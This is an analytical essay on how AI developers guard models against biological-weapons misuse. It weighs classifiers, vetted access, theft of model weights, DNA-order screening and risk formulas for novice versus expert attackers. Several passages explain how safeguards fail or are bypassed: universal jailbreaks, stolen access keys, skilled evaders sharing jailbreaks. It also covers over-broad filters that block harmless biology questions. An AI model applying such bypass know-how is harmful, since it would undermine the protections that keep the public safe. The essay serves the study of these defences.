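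Two cases are too few to show how often trained people succeed, and failed projects may never become public. But they do show that people with scientific training vary widely in ability. The sender of the letters had little need for a chatbot. Aum's biologists failed despite having training, money and time, so a good model might have helped people like them. The pathogen test also suggests that experts have something to gain, since the median expert scored below 31% on questions in their own field. An expert can look things up or ask a colleague, but a model may be quicker and more discreet.

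### When does failing to stop an expert matter?

A safeguard can only prevent the harm that AI would have added. Suppose a specialist has a 30% chance of success alone and 31% with an unguarded model. Perfect safeguards would lower the chance by one percentage point. If the specialist succeeds, the safeguards probably haven't failed, because the attack would almost certainly have succeeded without the model's help. Preventing it would depend on other measures, such as laboratory security and control over dangerous samples.

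Suppose a team like Aum's has a 1% chance of success alone and a 10% chance with the model. If the team can get past the safeguards, the safeguards fail to prevent nine percentage points of risk. The claim that experts don't need AI doesn't excuse this failure, because this team did need it.

Open-weight models change the second calculation. If an altered open model already gives the team a 7% chance, perfect safeguards on the closed model can prevent only the remaining three points. The same limit applies to novices. All these numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a developer could improve its safeguards every year and still prevent less harm each year if open models improved faster.

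## What would it take to stop experts as well?

To stop a hostile expert, a developer would have to block questions that honest scientists ask every day. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and developing a drug sometimes starts with a poison. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure medicine. Scientists developed it by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make human blood pressure crash. Someone who wanted to poison people might ask a chatbot the same questions as a chemist looking for a similar drug.

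### Why one filter blocks both

If a weapons scientist and a vaccine scientist type the same question, a classifier given only the question has to treat them alike. If the developer sets it to block 90% of such questions from hostile experts, it will also block 90% of them from honest ones. A better classifier can distinguish questions that only sound similar, such as a cook's question about botulism and a poisoner's, but it can't distinguish identical ones.

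Novices who want a known weapon need a narrower range of help than experts do. Specialists already know which agents are dangerous and roughly what a beginner would have to ask, so they can specify in advance what a classifier should block. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the company's classifiers as blocking "a narrow class of potentially harmful information". Anthropic has also called its refusal lines "quite broad" on the relevant topics. These descriptions can both be true if the classifiers block a lot of material about a few known weapons and allow most other biology.

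Nobody can write such a list for a weapon that doesn't exist yet. In February 2026, Anthropic compared the role a model might play in creating such a weapon to that of a team of world-class experts who help with hypotheses, design and repeated improvement. Most biological research also involves these activities.

OpenAI tries to get round the overlap by limiting detail. According to its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), it trains its models to give the general public "high-level insights that support expert understanding" on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering, and to leave out the detail that a novice could misuse. This lets scientists keep using the models, but hostile experts can use high-level insights too, so OpenAI's default hinders novices more than experts by design.

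### The standard at the expert threshold

Anthropic's standard for the expert threshold is that even attackers with plenty of money and staff should be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably. To test this, a developer needs attackers who are good at both biology and evasion, and few people are. OpenAI says that most expert testers of AI systems lack training in biological risks and may not be able to tell how harmful an answer is, while most biologists have little experience of exploiting a model's weaknesses. OpenAI works with both groups and pairs them up for its most sophisticated tests. A failed attack by such a pair would be better evidence that safeguards can stop an expert-backed team than failed attacks by many hackers working alone.

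Anthropic's classifiers probably don't meet this standard yet. Government testers have found universal jailbreaks for them, and the company's own automated system matched the best human attacks within two days. A team with millions of dollars might not be able to do the same, but Anthropic would have to show that such a team would probably fail.

Even a filter that nobody could jailbreak wouldn't stop experts by itself, because they can ask innocent-looking questions that its rules allow. The developer would also have to prohibit more kinds of questions, which would block more honest research.

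The developer also has to stop attackers from stealing the model. For the novice threshold, Anthropic recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft", such as central control over outside applications and software updates. In February 2026 it believed its own security would make theft difficult for most attackers, but not for sophisticated insiders or state-backed attackers. A lone novice is very unlikely to be either. But when Anthropic assessed the risk of novel weapons, it considered moderately well-resourced programmes, including secret ones that may already exist, and some of those could have both insiders and state backing.

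Anthropic had also removed some material from its training data to make its models less dangerous. It acknowledged that a sophisticated attacker who had the weights could plausibly undo this by training the model further.

### Anthropic's decision in February 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 report listed classifiers, bounties, user vetting and protection of the weights as measures against known weapons. Against novel weapons, it listed one current measure, continued monitoring of what the company's models could do, and mentioned wider use of classifiers only as a possibility for later. Monitoring doesn't stop anyone from misusing a model, though it can show the developer when stronger safeguards are needed.

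Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty, and the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible". It therefore had fewer safeguards against the threat it considered riskier. This may still be reasonable, because a safeguard that has major drawbacks and prevents little can be a poor choice even against a large risk.

Anthropic expected the benefit to be small in this case because it judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, couldn't give well-resourced teams substantial help with novel weapons. In one trial of the model, PhD-level scientists tried to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. Their protocols contained 5.6 critical failures on average, and Anthropic regarded anything above 1.8 as reassuring. Outside specialists found the model useful for reading and brainstorming quickly, but said it couldn't consistently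 produce new ideas or tell good ones from implausible ones.

Other results were less reassuring. On questions about the creative engineering of harmless organisms, Opus 4.6 scored 0.603, while people with PhDs scored 0.14. Anthropic called this a weak signal because it wasn't clear what score would indicate danger.

A rough calculation shows how much such a decision depends on guesswork. Suppose a stricter filter wrongly blocks a million questions from researchers, and each block wastes ten minutes of work worth $100 an hour. The total cost is about $17 million. Anthropic cites an estimate that COVID-19 did about $16 trillion of harm to the United States. The filter would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of an equally costly catastrophe by about one in a million.

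If the blocks also delayed a drug by one month, and the drug would save 1,000 lives a year, the delay would lead to about 83 deaths. At $10 million a life, the total cost would rise to about $850 million, and the filter would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by about one in 19,000 to be worthwhile. That reduction and the one required without the delay are both too small for anyone to measure, so people who agree about the biology could reasonably disagree about the filter.

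### Claude Fable 5 and the broad filter

By June 2026, Anthropic thought the benefit had grown. Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and Anthropic concluded that it could give a malicious actor significant uplift. The company released the model with almost all biology queries blocked, rather than hold it back for weeks or months while developing a narrower filter. This let programmers and everyone else outside biology use Fable 5 straight away. Anthropic expected the broad filter to block many harmless questions and accepted that trade-off.

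Blocked users still get an answer from a weaker model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch and Claude Opus 5 by August. This is usually better for an honest user than no answer. But if the weaker model's own safeguards let a question through, a hostile user loses only what the stronger model would have added to the answer.

That difference may not be large enough to stop an expert. Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses for one of the scientists Anthropic banned in 2026. If Anthropic keeps replacing the weaker model with newer ones, as it did that summer, blocked users will get steadily better answers. The weaker model will then need stronger safeguards of its own, and Anthropic will face the same choice about what to block.

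The broad filter drew a backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Fable 5 would send some biology and chemistry questions to an older model, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Their complaint was understandable, because Anthropic had promoted Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery.

In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the filter. Over several weeks its staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules for what it should block, describing harmless uses in much more detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, made new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Then they checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research.

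In Anthropic's tests, the change cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. People asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork should now rarely notice the filter, and doctors can get more help with clinical work. But the filter still blocks questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic said this meant Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

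The 85% is the drop in the number of questions the filter catches, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining catches are mistakes. Suppose the old filter caught 1,000 questions a day and the new one catches 150. If 100 of the original 1,000 were dual-use questions that Anthropic meant to block, and the new filter still catches them all, the other 50 are mistakes, or a third of the total. If only 20 were dual-use, 130 of the 150 are mistakes. The percentage also doesn't show how many dangerous questions the new filter misses.

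Anthropic made most of its progress on questions that are easy to tell apart from an expert's. A patient's question about a blood test is very different from a virologist's question about a pathogen, so a better classifier can allow the patient's question. Anthropic made much less progress on telling honest virologists from hostile ones. It kept blocking both and promised the honest ones another way to get access.

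Results from later versions suggest that this does little harm outside biology. Anthropic also offers the model behind Fable to vetted users as Claude Mythos, with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares the two on a test of scientific research tasks. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards interfered. The gap is small, but it is an average across many kinds of science, and a toxicologist whose work the filter blocks loses far more.

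### How vetted access works

A developer can block more requests without cutting off honest researchers if those researchers can get help through vetted access. Vetting can distinguish between two people who type the same question.

OpenAI asks applicants for biology research access to describe their organisation and what they plan to do. It also requires proof of their identity, their affiliation with the organisation and their authority to apply on its behalf. Incomplete or misleading answers can delay or prevent approval.

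Next, the developer assesses the organisation. OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls for its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which is open only to select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. In November 2025 Anthropic began asking in its own reviews whether an organisation's activities or planned use of Claude could substantially increase the overall risk of harm. This question matters for hostile experts because a weapons programme could operate from a genuine institute with excellent computer security.

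The developer then decides which people get access and which safeguards to loosen, and it can loosen some while keeping others. In June 2026, The Decoder reported that Anthropic planned to give selected researchers Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with those against hacking still in place. Keeping the hacking safeguards limits the damage if someone steals the account, and it hardly hinders a biologist, who rarely needs help breaking into computers.

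After approval, Anthropic keeps watching these customers' accounts and looks for leaked access keys, the codes that programs use to log in.

| Arrangement | Who can use it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's exemptions in February 2026 | Up to 10,000 users at one life-sciences company and a few hundred people elsewhere | Models without the live classifiers |
| Claude Gov | People with US Secret or Top Secret clearance, on isolated government networks | Models that don't require the live classifiers |
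| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life-science organisations | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards |
| OpenAI's special access programme | Select institutions with a service agreement | A less restricted version of OpenAI's services |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | Organisations with a legitimate life-science mission and control over who logs in | The same weights as GPT-6 Astra, with fewer refusals |

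Claude Gov has no fixed limit on users. Anthropic notes that millions of people hold the necessary clearances, though they also need access to the secret networks.

In June 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. R&D World reported that by September the company had begun inviting selected US organisations into a life-sciences programme developed with the US government. According to the Mythos 5.2 page, life-science researchers can now apply. This partly eases the problem with the August filter, but only for organisations that pass the review. An independent scientist or a small laboratory abroad may have a good reason to study a toxin and still find it hard to qualify.

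OpenAI divides access to hacking capabilities in a similar way. In September 2026 Axios reported that the company would limit GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, while the public version refuses advanced requests.

### Experts with real or stolen credentials

Vetting works best against people who can't show a good reason for access, and experts often can. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, an Army microbiologist sent them, and he would probably have passed any check of his employer, qualifications and research needs. A reviewer who confirms all of these still has no document that proves the applicant's good intentions.

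The number of people with access therefore matters, even if nearly all of them are honest. In February 2026, Anthropic's exemptions outside government could have covered about 10,300 people, if the large company had used its full allowance and "a few hundred" meant 300. If one in 10,000 such people were hostile, a group that size would have about a 64% chance of including at least one of them. If one in a million were hostile, the chance would be about 1%. Nobody knows the true rate, but the chance rises with every exemption Anthropic grants.

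A hostile person in the group might still need help they can't get from colleagues, but they would be using the model under their real name. This would considerably deter someone who fears prison, though less so someone whose government supports the project.

Other attackers could steal an honest scientist's password or an organisation's access key, which takes no knowledge of biology. In 2026, contractors got a key for Mythos Preview, which shows that people can sometimes reach a restricted model without passing the checks for it. A novice could also buy a stolen key, so a programme meant for experts can let beginners in if the developer or its customers protect it badly.

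Vetted users should be easier to monitor than the public, because there are far fewer of them and the developer knows what each organisation said it would do. If a company that applied to study snake venom asks about influenza, the developer has a reason to look more closely. A reviewer also has a good chance of noticing if a thief uses a stolen account for something unrelated to its owner's work. An employee who misuses their own account is harder to catch, because their dangerous questions may closely resemble the ones they ask for their job.

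Reviewers also need records. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring. If a weapons project lasted three months, its early records would be deleted before it ended, so reviewers would have to notice something suspicious early or see only part of the work. Keeping data longer would help, but drug companies have good reasons to keep their research secret.

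Anthropic has proposed a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which the customer stores the prompts and answers on its own systems and automated safety monitoring runs there. This could detect misuse by one employee without requiring Anthropic to hold the customer's secrets. It would be less reassuring if the customer itself were hostile, because the customer would control the computers that hold the evidence.

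### Screening DNA orders

Some controls don't depend on what a model answers. Laboratories often buy DNA made to order. Before shipping it, the manufacturer can compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. If it finds a worrying match, it can ask for an explanation or refuse the order.

This is a strong safeguard against novices, because a beginner who has no pathogen and no laboratory will struggle to explain why they need part of a dangerous virus. The check works equally well whether the person's instructions came from Claude, an altered open-weight model or a textbook, so it covers people whom deployment safeguards can't reach. It has also become more important because, according to Anthropic, cheaper DNA synthesis, standard kits and easy access to ordinary laboratory equipment may have lowered the practical barriers to biological attacks.

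Experts are more likely to have a way around this screening. The influenza researcher whom Anthropic banned probably worked in a group that already had samples of the virus, and so may not have needed to order anything. Other experts can order material for a genuine project at a respected institution and then misuse it. Screening also works best for sequences that someone has already identified as dangerous. For a new design, a manufacturer would have to judge what the sequence might do. Legitimate and dangerous orders overlap, as requests to an AI developer do, so stopping every doubtful order would delay vaccine and drug research.

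Screening orders and vetting AI users can also fail together. Suppose each check stops nine out of ten hostile experts. If the checks are independent, only one in 100 gets past both. But if both rely on the same university job and credentials, those who pass one will pass the other, and one in ten gets through. Checking the ordered sequence adds more protection than checking the customer's employer again, because it uses different information.

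Attackers can also look for a DNA manufacturer that doesn't screen orders, just as a user who gets a refusal can try another company's model, and this is a good argument for common rules. OpenAI called in 2025 for stronger screening that built on a recent US executive order, and Anthropic welcomed a US government plan to improve screening. Chemical weapons need separate controls because DNA screening is mostly irrelevant to them.

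OpenAI also wants better systems for detecting new pathogens early and more protection for infrastructure against biological threats. These measures could limit the harm from an attack whatever the attacker's skill. Anthropic is more pessimistic about relying on defence. It thinks strong protection against biological weapons is hard to build and an attack may come with little warning. It also finds it hard to see how AI could help defenders more than attackers, particularly when the weapon is novel.

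## How much of the total risk is removed when mainly novices are stopped?

Safeguards that stop most novices and few experts could remove most of the risk AI adds, or only a small part of it. It depends on how many people of each kind try to make a weapon, how much a model helps them, and how much harm they do if they succeed. A short formula combines these. For each type of attacker:

added harm = attempts × (chance of success with AI − chance without it) × harm per success

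The part in brackets is uplift. Safeguards remove a share, *e*, of the added harm. If *e* is 0.9, they prevent nine-tenths of the harm that an unguarded model would add.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. In one year, 100 novices try to make a weapon, and an unguarded model raises each novice's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.1%. Two expert teams also try, and the model raises each team's chance from 2% to 5%. A success does the same harm whoever achieves it. Safeguards remove 90% of the harm the model adds through novices and 20% of the harm it adds through experts.

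| | Novices | Expert teams | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes an unguarded model adds per year | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Successes the safeguards prevent | 0.081 | 0.012 | 0.093 |
| Added successes that remain | 0.009 | 0.048 | 0.057 |

The safeguards remove 62% of the added risk, and experts account for 84% of the risk that remains. With safeguards, the model would cause one extra successful attack about every 17 or 18 years, instead of about every seven.

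Little novice risk remains, so the developer gains little by further improving its defences against novices. Stopping every remaining novice would prevent another 0.009 successes a year. Raising *e* for experts from 20% to 35% would prevent the same number, although it might block far more legitimate research.

The 62% reduction applies only to the harm that AI adds. Without any AI, these attackers would still succeed 0.05 times a year on average, mostly because of the expert teams. With those attacks included, the safeguards lower the total from 0.2 to 0.107 successful attacks a year, a cut of a little under half.

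### Changing one assumption at a time

Tests of safeguards so far don't give a reliable value of *e* for either group, and the other numbers are no more reliable. The table shows what happens when one of these numbers changes, with the remaining harm measured in units of one successful novice attack.

| Change to the example | Added risk removed | Experts' share of what remains | Added harm that remains |
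|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 84% | 0.057 |
| An expert's success does ten times the harm | 29% | 98% | 0.489 |
| An open-weight model already offers half the novices' uplift | 35% | 49% | 0.098 |
| The model raises experts' chances only from 2% to 2.3% | 86% | 35% | 0.014 |
| 1,000 novices try instead of 100 | 86% | 35% | 0.138 |

If experts do more harm than novices, a developer can stop nearly all attackers and still leave most of the risk. Experts could plausibly do ten times as much harm if they pursue a different kind of weapon. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience suggests that tools for building known pathogens may help poorly resourced attackers most, while well-resourced ones may gain more from tools for designing new agents. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic was concerned that expert-backed teams might make novel weapons with the potential for damage "far beyond" that of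 COVID-19. There is less reason to expect such a large difference if an expert and a novice succeed with the same known weapon.

In the open-weight case, the closed model adds only half of novices' total uplift, so safeguards that block 90% of that half remove 45% of the total uplift for novices. Novices again make up about half of the remaining risk, so a developer would be wrong to turn its attention to experts because it thought it had solved the novice problem. The example also assumes that experts gain nothing from the open model. If the open model gives them half their uplift too, the safeguards remove only 31% of the total risk.

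The last two rows have the same percentages but very different amounts of remaining harm. Both changes make novices ten times as important relative to experts, so safeguards aimed at novices look better. With 1,000 novices, the remaining harm is more than twice that in the original example. A developer could then truthfully report that its safeguards remove 86% of the added risk, up from 62%, even though the public was in more danger than before.

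Developers can use different parts of the formula to argue that a model is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to help, so uplift is small. In a control case, the developer argues that safeguards are good enough, so *e* is large. In February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a control argument for known weapons and an inability argument for novel ones. An inability argument can justify weak safeguards against experts, but it gets weaker as models become more capable.

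### A safety case for novices only

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* offers a way to estimate *e* from tests in which people try to evade the safeguards. It defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and counts an attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it. The yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the number of attempts, *D* is the damage per success, *p(t)* is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates *R* with the guarded assistant and subtracts *R* with no assistant.

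In this method, safeguards work by making an attempt take longer. If a novice can use three answers a day, 60 answers take 20 days. If getting past the safeguards adds another 20 days in total, the novice's chance of success on day 40 is what it would have been on day 20 without them. Some people will give up before day 40.

The amount of risk removed therefore depends heavily on how many would-be attackers give up. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that of those who put in a month of effort, 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. Righetti based these estimates on past terrorist plots and a survey of forecasters, and compared them with data on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym membership. By these estimates, doubling the length of a project roughly halves the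 number of people who finish it.

Delay alone would then have to make a project ten times as long to remove 90% of the risk. Adding 40 hours of jailbreaking to a 480-hour project would stop only about 8% of attackers, which supports the critics who thought such a delay was too short to matter. An *e* of 0.9 for novices is plausible only if most of them lose their accounts, get answers too poor to use, or never find a working jailbreak.

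The method rests on six assumptions:

- No novice succeeds in less than two weeks.
- The number of attempts each year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
- Attempts are independent of one another.
- AI affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
- Novices ask a guarded model the same questions, in the same order, as they would ask an unguarded one.
- They want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

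The paper acknowledges that some of these are false, but argues that a developer can allow for that by choosing cautious enough numbers. It also simulates a sudden failure of the safeguards, when someone releases a universal jailbreak. In the example, risk takes three months to reach the developer's limit, because novices need time to use the answers. The developer has promised to respond within one month, so it can fix the problem or restrict access in time. But the three-month figure depends on the settings of the simulation, which the paper calls a "toy model", and the paper describes the one-month deadline as arbitrary.

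The calculation leaves out experts. To conclude that the overall risk is low, the developer must also show that its assistant can't add serious risk other than by helping novices along the route it has studied. The paper proposes that specialists judge this from tests of the model's abilities. In the worked example, leaving out the two expert teams would raise the share of risk removed from 62% to 90%, but the actual risk would stay the same.

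Extending this kind of safety case to experts would be difficult. The paper says such a case is hard to justify when a few requests are enough to cause great harm, and it leaves threats that develop quickly as an open problem. It also says testers will struggle to write a representative set of requests if there are many routes to harm. An expert may need only a few answers, and someone designing a novel weapon has many routes.

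### An estimate by level of education

Righetti estimates most of the numbers in the formula, but not how well safeguards work. He considers individuals and groups of up to five people who release a virus that causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. He multiplies six factors: the number of people with enough money and a given education, the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory, the share who would overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths.

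In his main scenario, which has no safeguards, AI enables an extra 10% of people with science or technology degrees to make such a virus and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

The table gives his central estimates before and after that change. The last row comes from multiplying them together and isn't a figure he reports.

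| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and technology graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, per million capable people | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Share of the added risk | 12% | 67% | 20% |

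Righetti labels the third row of his summary tables as the share who would be caught, but in his text and totals he treats it as the share who succeed.

In this calculation, people with PhDs account for about 74% of the risk before AI and about 21% with it, because AI makes so many graduates capable. About 88% of the added risk comes from people without PhDs. If safeguards removed 90% of that and 20% of the rest, they would remove about 81% of the added risk, compared with 62% in the invented example. This is the best numerical support for concentrating on novices, though the 90% and 20% are guesses.

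The estimate leaves out state programmes and larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo. Righetti chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could improve their chances more. He says his result may be best seen as a lower bound on the total biological risk from such AI systems. Including well-resourced teams would probably lower the 81%, because safeguards are less effective against them.

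The added risk also depends heavily on whether AI leads more people to attempt an attack. Righetti doubles the share of graduates and others who would attempt one, on the theory that a better chance of success makes an attack more attractive. Without that doubling, the added risk falls by about 46%. Visible safeguards might therefore prevent some attacks by making them look hopeless, an effect that jailbreak tests wouldn't detect.

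Righetti's figures are highly uncertain. His 90% range for expected deaths with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. Six specialists and five forecasters with strong records reviewed his work and gave a median estimate of 8,000 deaths, but they had seen his reasoning and estimates first. In 2025 Anthropic said that no quantitative estimate of the risk of AI helping people obtain such weapons could be "grounded in solid real-world statistics", and it assessed its safeguards mostly qualitatively.

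The share of risk that safeguards remove is less uncertain than the number of deaths, because the chance that an attack causes an epidemic and the deadliness of attacks cancel out if they are the same for every group. Differences between the groups do affect the share. Righetti thinks that between 0.03 and 3 in every million capable PhDs would attempt an attack each year. The safeguards in this calculation remove 89% of the added risk at the low end of that range and 49% at the high end. The figure would also fall to 49% if attacks by PhDs were ten times as deadly.

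Righetti assumes that a release is equally likely to cause an epidemic whoever makes it, but the median reviewer in both groups thought the chance varied with the attacker's education. He also suggests that later work could examine whether more sophisticated attackers would make deadlier viruses. In another of his scenarios, where AI or other technology also helps discover new viruses, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000. A safeguard that stopped only requests about known viruses would not prevent most of those additional expected deaths.

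In discussions summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), some participants emphasised that general AI systems could help a wider range of people, while others focused on specialised biological tools that could extend what sophisticated attackers can do. They disagreed mainly about which concern to focus on, and the formula requires an estimate for each.

### When weapons skill and evasion skill don't match

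In the worked example, all novices have the same *e*. Suppose five of the 100 are security professionals who are good at evading safeguards, which therefore remove only 20% of the harm these five would add, as with the expert teams. The overall share removed falls only from 62% to 60%. These five can get answers, but they still have a novice's poor chance of using those answers to make a weapon.

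Skilled evaders become much more dangerous if they share their methods. If one of them publishes a jailbreak that lowers *e* to 0.2 for every novice, the safeguards remove only 20% of the total added risk. If such a jailbreak were available one day in ten, and attackers benefited in proportion, the safeguards would remove 58%. A skilled evader with no interest in weapons can therefore increase the risk more by publishing a jailbreak than another does by trying to make a weapon alone.

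The example safety case allows for some of this. In it, the developer hires testers for their record of evading safeguards and lets them search for or buy jailbreaks as a novice could. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. But the argument requires only that testers be more competent than novices on average, so an exceptional novice could still do better than the tests suggest.

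Exceptional novices may also be the most likely to succeed. Righetti raised his estimates because people who manage the laboratory work are probably unusually able or persistent, and so more likely to overcome other obstacles. The same persistence could help someone find a jailbreak.

Suppose ten of the 100 novices account for half the harm that novices would add, and safeguards remove 50% of the harm from those ten and 95% from the other 90. The average reduction per novice is still about 90%, but the safeguards remove only 72.5% of the harm added through novices. The overall reduction in risk falls from 62% to about 52%. Tests on typical novices would miss this, because the novices who would add the most harm are rare.

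A biologist who is bad at evading safeguards can recruit someone who is good at it. The 20% for experts might be an average of 40% for a biologist working alone and 0% for a team that already includes a skilled evader. If the lone biologist recruits one, the safeguards no longer remove any of the harm added through experts, and the overall figure falls to 54%. The drop is modest because the safeguards were removing only 20% of that harm before.

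Recruitment in the other direction adds more risk, because a security professional who persuades a trained biologist to join turns a novice attempt into an expert one. In the example, an unguarded model adds as much risk through one expert team as through 33 novices, and safeguards raise that number to about 270. Even without AI, the new team would have a much better chance of succeeding than a novice.

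Finding a partner is dangerous for the attacker, however, because the person they approach may go to the police. Righetti cites a finding by Smith and colleagues that lone attackers were arrested an average of 1,900 days after their first preparations, compared with 370 days for terrorist groups. He cautions that it isn't clear how much illegal activity the lone attackers engaged in during that time. If groups are easier to catch, a novice who needs a biologist, or a biologist who needs someone skilled at evading detection, takes a risk that a person with both skills can avoid.

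## Was the novice threshold chosen because safeguards can meet it?

Graduates greatly outnumber people with PhDs, so a developer has a good reason to worry about novices first. But the developer might also start with novices because it thinks it can build safeguards that stop them.

The novice threshold could have come about in three ways. Developers may have chosen it because their existing safeguards could already stop novices. They may have chosen it because they judged that serious harm begins when novices get help, then built safeguards to meet it. Or they may have adopted a broad rule to prevent weapons misuse and decided later that this meant stopping novices.

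Only the first case matches the claim that developers set their threshold at novices because workable safeguards exist at that level. In the second, a developer chooses the threshold for other reasons and fits the safeguards to it. In the third, the developer keeps the threshold and the requirement but interprets the requirement in a way it can meet.

### The reasons developers give

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) gives two reasons for requiring stronger protection at the novice threshold. Helping novices "could greatly increase the number of actors who could cause this sort of damage", and Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to offset this. Neither reason depends on whether safeguards work, since the number of novices would matter even more if nothing could stop them from misusing a model.

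The same policy does describe the safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning" and says that Anthropic weighed risks and benefits when it developed its standards. This applies to the safeguards for AI research as well as those for weapons. Anthropic evidently considered whether it could meet its requirements, but that doesn't mean it moved the threshold to make them easier to meet.

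OpenAI uses five criteria to decide which areas of risk to track most closely. There must be a plausible route to harm, the harm must be severe, and people must be unable to cause it with existing tools. OpenAI must also be able to measure the relevant abilities, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. None of the criteria concerns whether the company can build safeguards. They apply to biology as a whole, so they don't explain why the first threshold concerns novices. OpenAI separates its two levels by the kind of threat, with High covering increases in existing risks and Critical covering new ones "with no ready precedent".

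Neither company includes feasibility among its stated reasons for starting with novices. The claim that feasibility motivated them is therefore an inference, and other explanations are possible.

One possible reason is that developers expected models to help novices with known weapons before they could help experts with new ones. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who has written about AI thresholds for the Carnegie Endowment, favours thresholds for capabilities that might emerge fairly soon. OpenAI's models have so far followed the expected order. The company had already rated models High in biology when it released GPT-Rosalind-6 in October 2026. Infobae reported that OpenAI rated this model one level below Critical in biology, but Critical in cybersecurity.

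Developers may also have chosen the novice threshold because help to novices is easier to test. A company can run trials with science graduates, as Anthropic did, because specialists know what a good plan for obtaining a known virus looks like. Nobody can fully check a design for a new weapon without making something close to it. Developers do consider how easy a capability is to test. OpenAI's criterion is one example, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company's tests for automated research focus on AI research partly because it is "more tractable to assess" than other fields.

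Tests of whether models can do original biological research are still at an early stage. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several, some of which the company calls exploratory. In one, a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, and its predictions are compared with 21 unpublished results from seven academics. If each result counted as one yes-or-no guess, coin tosses would get at least two-thirds right about 9% of the time. In another, a model has to invent methods for predicting biological data, and novelty is scored separately from accuracy. A third simulates laboratory work on three harmless organisms.

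These tests measure abilities that might help an expert make a weapon, but they measure what OpenAI fears only indirectly. That fits the explanation about testing, though only loosely. Difficulty in testing didn't stop OpenAI from setting an expert threshold in biology, the Critical level, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on tests for it.

### What existed when Anthropic set the threshold

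Anthropic's own account suggests that it set the novice threshold before it had safeguards that could meet it, rather than fitting the threshold to safeguards that already worked. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic says that when it made its commitment, almost anyone could easily use a universal jailbreak. It describes the commitment as a promise to solve a "challenging technical problem".

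The table sets out the order of events.

| Date | What Anthropic did | State of its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Published its first policy | Public universal jailbreaks easy to use |
| October 2024 | Defined a weapons threshold around people with basic technical backgrounds | Stronger safeguards still in development |
| March 2025 | Added an expert threshold, concerned with state programmes | No safeguards specified for experts |
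| May 2025 | Activated the stricter protections | Classifiers in service |
| February 2026 | Rewrote the expert threshold to cover expert-backed teams | Planned protection of similar strength on more topics |
| May 2026 | Reworded the expert threshold around scarce expertise | Same plan |

Anthropic wrote the 2025 report about its own past, at a time when it wanted to show that it had kept its promise. But an October 2024 document supports the report's account. In it, Anthropic wrote that its teams were "currently developing and building" the safeguards, and it described most of them in the future tense.

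That doesn't rule out a weaker version of the claim. By October 2024 Anthropic had a detailed plan for classifiers and may have been fairly confident they would work. The company could have chosen a threshold for which it *expected* to have safeguards in time.

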